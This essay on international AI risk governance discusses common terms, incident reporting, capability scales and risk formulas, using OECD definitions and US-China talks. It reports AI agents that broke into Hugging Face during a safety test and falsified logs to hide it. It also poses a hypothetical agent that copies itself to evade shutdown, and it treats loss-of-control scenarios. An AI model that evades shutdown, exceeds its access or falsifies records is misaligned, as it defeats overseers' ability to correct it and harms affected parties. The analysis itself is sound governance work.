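# What states could agree on before a shared probability of AI catastrophe

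## What a shared probability needs, and what could be agreed without one

Frontier AI usually means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. These models write text and software and can, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments and researchers worry that such systems could lead to harm on a very large scale. An attacker could use one to disable a power grid or make a biological weapon, or people could lose control of a system altogether. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

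No group of states has agreed how likely an AI catastrophe is, although the subject had reached heads of government by the autumn of 2026. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty political leaders, company heads and researchers. He wrote afterwards that there was "a shared understanding of the situation", as translated by NDTV in *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

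A *common estimate* is a probability of a defined AI catastrophe over a stated period that several states accept as a basis for decisions. "A one percent chance of disaster" would not qualify, because it doesn't define the disaster or give a period. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, 2026) repeats computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that advanced AI could end humanity within thirty years. That estimate specifies an event and a period, but it is one scientist's judgement, and no group of states has adopted it. A common estimate could be a wide range, as long as governments were prepared to act on it.

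### Why states have no common estimate

The evidence is thin for the dangers that matter most, those that depend on future capabilities. Researchers have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for these, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds robust data for some other harms, such as those from AI-generated media. Experts' views on the likelihood of losing control vary widely, as Inside Privacy noted in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*. The Report, which covers evidence from before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control.

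Later events made that judgement look less secure. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites Reuters reporting that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. An analyst can read this as a sign that agents break out easily or that something stops them well short of catastrophe, and any estimate will change a lot depending on which reading the analyst prefers.

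No AI catastrophe has ever happened, so its probability can't be estimated from past cases the way a motor insurer prices a policy from millions of crashes. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out that the shortage of data on harm directly linked to AI makes it hard to check any risk model against reality, though they allow that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on that risk. The usual substitute is expert elicitation, in which an analyst puts structured questions to specialists and combines the probabilities they give. How well this works for frontier AI remains underexplored, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

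Governments also cannot simply adopt a probability from the companies. The safety frameworks that AI developers publish set thresholds for what a model can do, and Murray and colleagues stress that a capability is only a source of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer for deciding which capabilities to track without explicitly estimating the probability of harm.

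Accepting a number would also put governments under pressure to act on it. Murray and colleagues count it as a benefit of quantified risk that regulators can use it to set and enforce limits. Their example is American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,155 aircraft-years. For a government in a technological race, the prospect of such limits is a reason to avoid the number. If it accepted a probability of 1 in 200 a year, it would have trouble explaining why it carried on as before, and its rivals could quote the figure back at it.

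The AI race between the United States and China is real. President Trump said at the time of the September agreement that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. And because there is no record of catastrophes to test estimates against, a government cannot easily tell whether a rival's estimate is sincere or chosen to suit its interests.

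### Four partial steps

Governments that act early may choose useless or harmful measures, but waiting for better evidence may leave their societies exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". In the meantime, governments can take a *partial step*, meaning an agreement on terms, reports, scales or disclosures that contains no probability of catastrophe.

Common terms are shared definitions, most importantly of what counts as an AI incident, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has already defined. Even naming the subject can be awkward. The US government now uses the term "super intelligence", and China's foreign ministry says it respects the American wording but itself writes "artificial intelligence", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

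Incident reporting means developers tell an authority, or states tell one another, when something goes wrong. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each need a domestic reporting system before they could agree on when to notify each other.

A capability scale is an ordered set of levels for what an AI system can do, defined by tests or descriptions, so that two governments can rate different systems by the same standard. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies already have thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but that they have no common benchmark.

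An assumption-disclosure template is a shared form on which each state lists the inputs and judgements behind its own risk assessment. Filling it in does not oblige a state to accept other states' answers.

Governments and companies have begun to commit to parts of this. Participants in Macron's meeting signed a declaration, the Paris Call, promising a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publication of non-sensitive results in standardised formats, and stronger mechanisms for reporting serious incidents. The commitments that ABC Color lists in *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) do not include a probability. Such commitments are attractive because rivals can sign them and go on competing. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, based a proposal on that premise in July 2026. It includes a shared computing-power threshold for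 the most powerful systems and incident reports within about 72 hours, as The Free Press Journal reported in *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*.

### Rates, probabilities and the formula

Breaking a probability of catastrophe into parts helps show what such agreements could contribute to it. Safety engineers do this for nuclear plants, starting from an initiating event, such as a failed component, and mapping what could follow from it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to AI systems.

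A *rate* is a number of events per unit of something, such as crashes per million flights or burglaries per year, and can be any size from zero up. A *probability* runs from 0, for the impossible, to 1, for the certain. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) also distinguish probability from frequency. They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, which one could in principle count, and "probability" for a measure of a state of knowledge. They define probability values using a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who assigns an event a probability of 0.632 is exactly as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less. This definition covers events that have never happened, so an AI catastrophe can have a probability without a track record. To the objection that the data are too poor, Kaplan and Garrick reply that with insufficient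 data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability".

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. The chance that a particular house burns down tonight is tiny, but it is large given that the kitchen is on fire. For AI, Wisakanto and colleagues multiply three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it given that it exists, and that harm follows given the misuse.

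Now take a single *pathway* to catastrophe. Say an agent breaks out of its test environment and spreads through outside networks until nobody can stop it. The yearly rate of catastrophe along this pathway is

λ = E × r × b

Here E is *exposure*, the amount of AI activity in a year in which such an incident could happen. A natural unit is the system-year, one system running for one year. The second factor, r, is the number of initiating events (break-outs, in this case) per unit of exposure. The third, b, is the probability that all the *barriers* fail once an initiating event has happened. A barrier is any safeguard that can still stop the event from becoming a catastrophe, such as monitoring software, a person with an off switch, or the defences of the networks under attack.

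Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10,000 system-years of activity a year and 0.002 break-outs per system-year. That makes 20 break-outs a year. If all the barriers fail in 1 out of 10,000 break-outs, then λ = 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002 catastrophes a year, or one every 500 years on average.

There are other pathways, and their rates add up. The total, Σλ, converts into the probability of at least one catastrophe in a year:

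P = 1 − exp(−Σλ)

If catastrophes strike independently of one another, the chance of a year with none is exp(−Σλ), or 2.718… raised to the power −Σλ, and P is 1 minus that chance. Suppose a second pathway, through a biological weapon, has a rate of 0.003. Then Σλ = 0.005 and P is 0.499 percent, practically the same as the rate. The conversion matters when rates are high or periods are long. A rate of 2 a year cannot be a probability, but it corresponds to a probability of 0.86. For ten years at 0.005 a year, the exponent is −0.05 and the probability is 4.9 percent. The formula can also convert a probability into a rate. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent over thirty years corresponds to an average rate of between 0.35 and 0.74 percent a year.

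Murray and colleagues use nearly the same decomposition. In their models of cyberattacks, the number of attackers times the number of attempts each makes per year corresponds to E × r, and the probability of success at every stage of the attack corresponds to b. They then multiply by the harm in dollars. The formula for λ has no such factor, because the definition of the catastrophe already sets a minimum of harm. Two governments could therefore agree on P and still have very different disasters in mind. Kaplan and Garrick argue that a single number is not enough to convey a risk, and that it takes a family of curves showing how likely damage of each size is and how sure the analyst is of that likelihood.

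### Where each step enters the formula

A shared probability needs agreed definitions before anyone can count events. The 700 agents at Hugging Face could defensibly be counted as one initiating event or as 700, so r can differ by a factor of 700 between people who agree about what the agents did. The other end of the pathway needs a definition too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that their systems are safe, finds it unclear which hazardous events developers should look for in a frontier system, and writers on the subject do not all mean the same harms by "catastrophic".

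Incident reports provide the count of initiating events, which is the numerator of r, but not the denominator, E. If reports double in a year, the systems may have become more dangerous, or people may have used them twice as much, and we need a figure for E to tell which. Reports can also provide some information about b if they record which barriers held and which failed.

Capability levels also help when there is too little operating history to yield a rate. A new model has none, and even an old one may not have enough. Kaplan and Garrick discuss the same problem with turbines. To estimate how often a turbine trips at one power plant, an analyst combines general engineering knowledge, that plant's own record, and the record of similar turbines at similar plants. Putting several AI systems on one level assumes that they are similar enough for analysts to pool their records and treat r and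 b as roughly the same for all of them. This is a bold assumption. The same model has a higher b behind weaker safeguards, and Murray and colleagues warn that analyses based on capability often miss the behaviour of attackers and the choice of target.

That leaves a good deal of judgement, which states could record in disclosure templates. A state would enter its values for E, r and b and say where each came from. For b the source would often have to be "expert opinion", since nobody has watched every barrier fail. The state would also list the pathways it had added together, which may be the most revealing entry. *Dark Speculation* (2025) holds that the central limitation of current analysis is the inability to fill in the list of possible catastrophes, many of which analysts have not anticipated. Kaplan and Garrick answered the same complaint about nuclear reactors by proposing a category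 called "other", with its own probability, for everything nobody had thought of. That makes the list logically complete, but somebody still has to choose the value. In the invented example, an analyst who gave "other" a rate of 0.02 would raise P from 0.5 to about 2.5 percent, and no incident report could show whether that rate was reasonable.

Kaplan and Garrick wrote that two rational observers with identical evidence must assess a risk identically. If they are right, states that share definitions, records, scales and assumptions are most of the way to a common estimate and have only the arithmetic left to do. Many statisticians reject the claim, arguing that two reasonable people can start from different prior beliefs. Governments also keep some of their evidence secret and have a stake in the answer. They might fill in E and r together, keep b and the list of pathways to themselves, and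 find the result comfortable enough that nobody presses for more. It is therefore unclear whether filling in the parts would produce a shared probability or only a more limited agreement.

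## Agreeing on terms

The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income democracies, has made the most developed attempt at a shared vocabulary for AI incidents. Its members include the United States but not China, which limits what its wording can settle between the two. Still, its 2024 definitions of an AI incident and an AI hazard are useful for studying how governments agree on words, because the OECD published an early version as well as the final one.

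### How the OECD arrived at its definitions

Experts began discussing how to define an AI incident in informal workshops between July and October 2022. In November, OECD staff presented a working definition to the group in which member governments discuss AI policy. It covered events in which the development or use of an AI system "caused harm to person(s), property, or the environment" or infringed human rights (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023, *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition*).

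Stocktaking means collecting the definitions that others already use. The OECD team reviewed more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, from environmental management to banking. Nearly all started from harm, whether actual, potential or both, but their vocabulary varied much more. One jurisdiction may call an event an "accident" while another calls it a "serious incident". Perset and colleagues also list the pairs "anomaly" and "hazard", and "catastrophe" and "emergency".

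Meanwhile, the OECD had set up an expert group whose co-chairs included officials from the European Commission and the White House. The OECD sent new drafts to member governments in November 2023 and February 2024, and national delegations commented. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) names delegates from Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and elsewhere in its acknowledgements, but it doesn't attribute any objection to a country. The best evidence of what the bargaining changed is therefore the difference between the 2022 wording and the paper's final wording.

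The final definition of an AI incident names a cause, a link and a harm. The cause is the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems. The link is that this "directly or indirectly leads to" the harm, where the 2022 version had simply "caused". And the harm must be of at least one of these kinds:

- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
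- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition of an AI hazard covers the same causes and the same list of harms, but requires that the event "could plausibly lead to" one of those harms. Near misses count as hazards.

Some of this wording came from the European Union, which was finishing its AI Act at the time. Perset and Aranda name the Act's definition of a "serious incident" as one of their bases, and it already contained "directly or indirectly leads to". The EU text refers to obligations under "Union law", which the OECD changed to "the applicable law". This change lets Japan or Mexico use the definition without adopting European law, but the same act can then be an incident in one country and legal in another.

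The responsible OECD committee approved the paper in writing on 14 March 2024, one day after the European Parliament adopted the AI Act. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, the whole process took more than 18 months. The paper still labelled each definition "draft", although Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) repeat the two main ones without that label in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*.

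### What the wording leaves to each state

The OECD meant its definitions to be loose. Perset and colleagues wanted a common denominator that would still give each jurisdiction room for its own needs and laws. Diplomats have long used vague wording to get agreements that precise wording would have prevented. The English text of Resolution 242, which the UN Security Council passed after the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict" and doesn't specify whether this means all of them. The French text has "des territoires occupés", which many readers take to mean all of them. The Council was able to agree on the resolution, but governments have argued ever since about which territories it covers.

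"Directly or indirectly" is also loose. Suppose a payments company lets an AI system write some of its software, and an engineer approves the code. Three months later a fault in the code stops card payments for a day, and a diabetic who can't buy insulin dies. The outage is an AI incident because Perset and Aranda count financial harm as harm to property. It would also be a *serious* AI incident if the AI system indirectly led to the death. A lawyer who asks only whether the patient would have lived without the faulty code will conclude that the system did. Another lawyer may ask whether anyone could have foreseen the death, or whether the engineer's approval broke the chain of causation, and may well conclude that it did not. The definition contains no rule for choosing between these tests. The OECD's later reporting form at least lists possible links between a system and an incident, so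 whoever files a report can state which link they mean.

The reference to applicable law affects the count more than one might expect. Perset and Aranda give the example of a developer who trains a model on proprietary information, which may infringe copyright before anybody has used the model. This is an AI incident in a country that forbids such training, but may not be one in a country that permits it.

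The OECD lets countries that class elections as critical infrastructure file an attack on an election under infrastructure, and lets other countries file it under harm to communities. The attack counts as an incident in both categories, but an infrastructure disruption is "serious" only if it is also irreversible, and harm to communities doesn't have to be. For example, AI-generated instructions might send thousands of voters to the wrong polling stations, and a court might order a new vote a month later. A country that files this under infrastructure could reasonably conclude that the disruption was reversible and the incident not serious, while a country that files it under harm to communities could conclude that it was serious. Perset and Aranda accept such differences because they hold that seriousness depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it for itself.

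With hazards the difficulty goes deeper, because "plausibly" is a probability that nobody has written down. Say that a thousand odd events happen in a year and that two governments agree, for every one of them, on the chance that it would have led to harm. For 100 events the chance was above 1 in 100, for another 300 it was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and for the rest it was lower still. A government that thinks "plausible" starts at 1 in 100 will record 100 hazards. One that starts at 1 in 10,000 will record 400. They agree on all the facts and all the probabilities, and their hazard statistics still differ by a factor of four. (A definition could specify a minimum probability, but then governments would have to estimate probabilities for each event, and the attraction of a partial step was that it could do without them.)

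The definition of a hazard also includes a "circumstance", so a hazard doesn't have to be an event. Perset and Aranda explain that elements of a system's design, training or operating context can be hazards. This raises the Hugging Face counting problem again, because an analyst could record a weakness shared by 10,000 copies of a model as one hazard or as 10,000.

The OECD term closest to "catastrophe" is an *AI disaster*, a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. This threshold is much lower than what most people worried about AI catastrophe have in mind, since a disaster can be local and brief. Whether an event qualifies also depends on whom it affects. A three-day power cut might exceed the resources of a small island state but not those of Germany. The probability of at least one AI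 disaster next year would therefore be far higher than the probability of human extinction, and it would depend partly on how well the world's poorer communities cope with emergencies.

The OECD definitions are still useful because they settle points that officials could otherwise dispute. Near misses are classed as hazards, deliberate misuse counts as use, psychological harm counts as harm to health, and problems arising between several AI agents are also covered. But other specialists have not simply adopted the OECD wording. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses its own working definition and notes that no consensus on the meaning of "incident" had emerged by July 2025, more than a year after the OECD published its definition.

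### From agreed words to law

Legislators have used another OECD definition, of an *AI system*, much more widely. OECD governments adopted it in 2019 and revised it in 2023. Under the revised version, an AI system is a machine-based system that "infers" from its input what to produce, for example a forecast, a text, a suggestion or a decision, and what it produces can affect the physical world or a virtual one. The EU AI Act's wording is nearly the same as the OECD's. The main difference is that the EU includes in the definition itself what the OECD says in a separate sentence, that systems vary in autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI follows the OECD text even more closely.

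The US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 closely follows the OECD's older definition, in which an AI system works towards "human-defined objectives". The OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023 and now refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", which makes it easier to include a system whose goals nobody wrote down. The change makes no difference for a chatbot that drafts letters. But if an agent started to pursue something its developers never asked for, a lawyer could argue that the American definition doesn't cover it. The argument is probably weak, because somebody gave the agent its original task, but two definitions from the same source can still differ on the cases that matter for catastrophe.

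The EU definition of AI relies largely on the word "infers", which is meant to separate AI from ordinary software. That word needs interpretation, and in February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which programs the definition covers. Another country could adopt the definition word for word and still decide that it covers different programs.

The shared definition of "AI system" has spread much further than that of "AI incident", partly because it came about five years earlier. Companies that sell the same software in many countries also want each country to define AI in the same way. There is less commercial demand for a shared definition of an incident, which mostly creates a shared duty to disclose incidents.

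States, including China, could agree on terms through standards bodies. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard of AI concepts and terminology, comes from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission in which both the American and the Chinese standards bodies take part. The standard is voluntary, and its definition of an AI system also refers to human-defined objectives. The standard adds terms about control. For example, a system is *controllable* if a human or another external agent can intervene in its functioning.

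The European Union and the United States took a more modest approach with their joint list of AI terms, first published in 2023 with 65 entries. They drew heavily on existing definitions and didn't change either side's law. Such a list is useful mainly because it helps officials notice when they are using the same word differently, and a non-binding document is unlikely to do much more.

### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

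The United States and China have so far agreed on less than that. President Trump hosted President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, and each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list.

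| | American fact sheet | Chinese list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose of the new channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Agreement on the term itself | both countries to use "super intelligence" | no such item |

The American term was only days old. On the Monday of that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced that the talks would be called the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). The next day, Trump declared that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in its official communications. After the summit, he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times'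 *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*. The Chinese foreign ministry politely left each side to use its own term. It said that it respected the American choice and that the parties could talk further "to seek consensus", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

There are two reasons to doubt that "super intelligence" is just the new American name for AI. If it were, the wording would matter little, and an interpreter could deal with it. First, The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026) reports that, according to the fact sheet, the countries use the term for "applicable technologies", and neither government has published a list of those technologies. Second, AI researchers already use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than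 people at practically everything. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses "SI" for AI in general, but also quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, on a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". No such system exists, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing event could use the word in Wang's sense and claim that there had been no SI incident. That would be a bad-faith reading, but nothing in the published summary rules it out. Neither article defines "incident".

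The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that, under a new understanding between them, people would always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and SI would not act autonomously "for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). These standards differ, because a navy that let software alone decide where a patrol drone flies would break a rule about "any" military decision but not one about "major" actions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. They would have to do so without an agreed text, since VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. In Xinhua's version, Xi told Trump the two countries should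 make sure that AI "remains under human control".

A day later Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but gave no details of what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had opposed guardrails in September, so this was a change of position. It is hard to tell how much the two men agreed on, because "guardrails" could mean anything from a hotline to a ban.

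Specialists from the two countries had started on the vocabulary earlier and in more detail. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and international security since 2019, which includes work on a glossary of AI terms. Translation is one source of confusion, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists tend to use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks. When Xinhua's English service writes of "security risks associated with AI", another translator could probably have rendered the Chinese original as "safety risks". An American official might think the first version is about hackers and the second is about systems that go wrong by themselves. Specialists can fix this in a glossary by giving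 both meanings and asking writers to specify one. But the participants in the dialogue don't speak for their governments, so officials can ignore the result.

### "Loss of control" under two readings

Shared terms reduce disagreement when the parties accept the same facts but classify them differently. If one official counts near misses as incidents and another doesn't, agreeing on a definition ends the dispute without changing what either believes about the world. Shared terms help less when the parties disagree about what happened or could have happened, and they can do harm if the parties unknowingly use them in different senses.

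"Loss of control" is a good test of agreement on terms because both governments worry about it and the phrase sounds clear. Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to manage its computing. The agent detects a planned shutdown that would interrupt its task and copies itself to rented servers in another country. The company notices after 31 hours and sends its normal stop command, which has no effect on the copy. Nine hours later, the firm that owns the servers switches them off, and the only damage is a $2,000 bill.

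On a broad reading, people have lost control of a system when it acts outside its authorised limits and its operators can't stop it by their usual means. This event meets that definition for at least the nine hours after the stop command failed. On the narrow reading, which follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the system has to be outside *anyone's* control, with no clear way to regain it. The event doesn't meet that definition, since the owner of the servers could have cut their power at any time. The system also stayed controllable in the ISO sense, because an external agent could intervene. In OECD terms, the event is an AI incident because of the bill, and arguably also a serious hazard, but neither label settles whether anyone lost control.

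If two governments define "loss of control" differently, one may report a loss of control and the other none, even though they agree on all the facts. Each may then suspect the other of exaggerating or covering up.

The two readings of "loss of control" cause more confusion when the governments use the term in a calculation. This example uses the formula λ = E × r × b again, with 10,000 system-years of activity a year and invented values for r and b. The government with the broad reading counts 20 losses of control a year, so its r is 0.002 per system-year. It thinks 1 in 10,000 of these would end in catastrophe, which gives λ = 0.002 a year. The government with the narrow reading believes a true loss of control happens only once in 250 years, so its r is 0.0000004 per system-year. But it thinks half of such events would end in catastrophe, which also gives λ = 0.002 a year.

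The two governments agree completely about the danger. Their published values for "the rate of loss of control" differ by a factor of 5,000, and their values for "the probability of catastrophe given loss of control" differ by the same factor in the opposite direction. Suppose an international panel takes the rate from the government with the better incident records and the conditional probability from the one with the better modellers. It multiplies 10,000 by 0.002 by 0.5 and gets ten catastrophes a year.

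A negotiator could find hidden disagreements over a definition with fairly little effort by giving both delegations the same dozen invented events and asking each delegation to classify them independently before signing anything. Since the facts are fixed, different answers would show that the delegations interpret the definition differently. They can then choose one reading or give the two readings different names. Sometimes they will prefer ambiguous wording because it's the only version their governments will accept. That can be sensible in a political declaration, whose wording won't be used in calculations, but it's a bad choice for a term that will label a column of numbers.

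They could also record what people observed instead of using the term "loss of control": what the agent had permission to do, what it did, when someone first tried to stop it, what finally stopped it, and how long that took. In the freight company's case, governments with either interpretation of the term could record that stopping the agent took nine hours.

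## Recording incidents in a common format

Governments that want to compare incidents, and not just the terms they use for them, need to record the same facts about each one. In March 2025, the OECD published a form with 29 fields for this in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, by Perset and colleagues. A country can adopt the form without changing its laws and can still respond to incidents however it likes.

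### From 88 criteria to 29

The OECD team drew on four sources: the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems; its portal of product recalls from 47 jurisdictions; its AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers news reports; and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms and near-harms run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Together these contained 88 criteria, each a single item of information such as the country or the type of harm.

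The team kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources, including the country, the sector and the affected groups. The OECD calls these "recurrent". The team then added 19 "complementary" criteria for important details the ten had missed, such as who is submitting the report and how large the harm was. The rule for the first ten favours what databases already record over what a risk analyst would need.

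The criteria fall into eight groups, which the OECD calls dimensions.

| Dimension | Candidates | Kept | Mandatory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident metadata (title, date, country and so on) | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | 0 |
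| Other information | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 88 | 29 | 7 |

The team cut technical information the most. It had 25 candidates about training data and models and kept four, all of them optional.

Ten of the fields let the submitter tick any number of options from a list. Six are checkboxes, most with room for a short explanation. The others take free text, a date or uploaded documents, or combine text with a list, and only two fields require a single choice. Perset and colleagues expected ready-made answers to make reports easier to compare. They were probably right, although nearly every list also offers "other".

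The severity field has five categories: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. These mix how bad an event was with how bad it could have been. An AI agent coming within one safeguard of shutting down a national power grid would be a serious hazard, while a chatbot wrongly cancelling somebody's flight would be an incident. Anyone who reads the list as a scale from mild to severe will rank the cancelled flight higher, even though the near miss is much stronger evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. The form also allows multiple answers for severity, so a submitter could tick both "hazard" and "incident".

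### What a complete report can leave out

A report needs only seven of the 29 fields to be complete:

- a title
- a description
- the AI system's relation to the incident, such as direct cause, contributing factor or human error
- information about the submitter
- supporting material, such as a document or a link
- severity
- harm type

Suppose a woman reports that a chatbot told her to take the wrong dose of a medicine. She describes what happened, ticks "direct cause", identifies herself as the person affected, attaches a screenshot, and chooses "incident" and "physical". Her report is complete without the date, the country, the chatbot's name or the company that made it. An authority that receives 200 such reports may be unable to tell whether they describe 200 events or one event that 200 people noticed, or how many chatbots they involve.

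The OECD asks for so little because it wanted a form that anybody could fill in. A patient, for example, often won't know which version of a model she was using, and if she had to answer, she might guess or give up. Reports like hers are useful because companies' own monitoring misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

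The chatbot's developer knows the date and the version, but the form doesn't require even the developer to report them. Perset and colleagues allow anyone who builds a reporting system on their format to make more fields mandatory, so a government could require companies to fill in more fields than patients.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes a more demanding list of what a mandatory reporting regime should collect. The regime would be one part of a system that also takes voluntary reports and reports from citizens. As Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, the list consists of the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the affected organisations and people, and the surrounding context. The proposal also covers near misses. The OECD form has fields for most of these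 components but, of these, requires only the harm and its severity. It also requires two items that CSET does not list separately, supporting material and the system's relation to the incident.

Neither list is enough to compute an incident rate. The OECD form's closest measure of exposure is an optional field for "breadth of deployment", with four named answers: pilot project, narrow, broad and widespread. "Widespread" could describe both an app with 5,000 users spread over a dozen countries and a chatbot with 500 million users. Replacing the words with a number would help, but only for systems that had an incident. A rate also has to include all the systems that ran for a year without trouble, and nobody files incident reports about those. Governments would have to collect data on them separately.

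The form also collects little information about barriers. Its optional field on actions taken covers what people did to stop the event or repair the damage, but none of the 29 fields covers which safeguards failed and which held. An analyst would learn this only if the submitter had included it in the description.

### Two governments report the same intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, by agents that OpenAI was testing, shows how much the answers can vary. In a statement quoted by OODA Loop (2026), Hugging Face said the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that it found no evidence of tampering with public models.

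The answers below show how two governments might fill in the form. Government A reads the definitions narrowly, and Government B reads them broadly. The answers are invented, but an official could defend each of them. An asterisk marks a mandatory field.

| Field | Government A | Government B | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title* | AI agents leave test environment | AI agents break into Hugging Face | Wording differs |
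| Description* | Agents under test at OpenAI entered another company's systems | Same | Agree |
| Relation to the incident* | Human error | Direct cause | **Differ** |
| Submitter* | Government body | Government body | Agree |
| Supporting material* | The companies' public statements | Same | Agree |
| Severity* | Serious hazard | Incident | **Differ** |
| Harm type* | Economic/property (potential) | Economic/property, reputational, critical infrastructure | **Differ** |
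| Date of first known occurrence | 11 July | 9 July | **Differ** |
| Country | United States | United States | Agree |
| AI system | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | Same | Agree |
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Agree |
| Quantification of harm | Blank | Five platforms affected | **Differ** |
| Link to critical infrastructure | Not ticked | Information and communications | **Differ** |
| Breadth of deployment | Pilot project | Widespread | **Differ** |
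| Interaction of several AI systems | Not ticked | Ticked | **Differ** |
| Highest level of autonomy | High | High | Agree |

The difference in severity matters most, because Government A's annual statistics will count the event as a hazard, while Government B's will count it as an incident. Government A's case is weaker. Hugging Face's staff had to investigate and clean up, which costs money, and the OECD counts financial harm as harm to property. But Government A could reply that all security teams routinely investigate intrusions, and that the definition wasn't meant to cover the cost of ordinary work.

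On how the system relates to the incident, Government A can point to the OECD's own explanation of "human error", which includes an operator's inadequate monitoring. The security firm Recorded Future takes a similar view in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Government B can answer that nobody told the agents to do what they did. The form lets submitters tick every relationship that applies, so both governments could tick both boxes if they compared drafts first.

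The dates differ because the sources mark the start of the attack differently. Fortune (2026) uses information from Hugging Face to date the attack from 9 to 13 July. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* gives 11 July, which its editors inferred from the company's account of that weekend. The two-day difference doesn't affect an annual count. The answers on breadth of deployment are a more serious problem, because they are at opposite ends of the list. Government A describes the test, which was internal, while Government B describes GPT-5.6 Sol, which, unlike the other model, was already in use outside OpenAI. The form doesn't specify whether the field refers to the test or the model.

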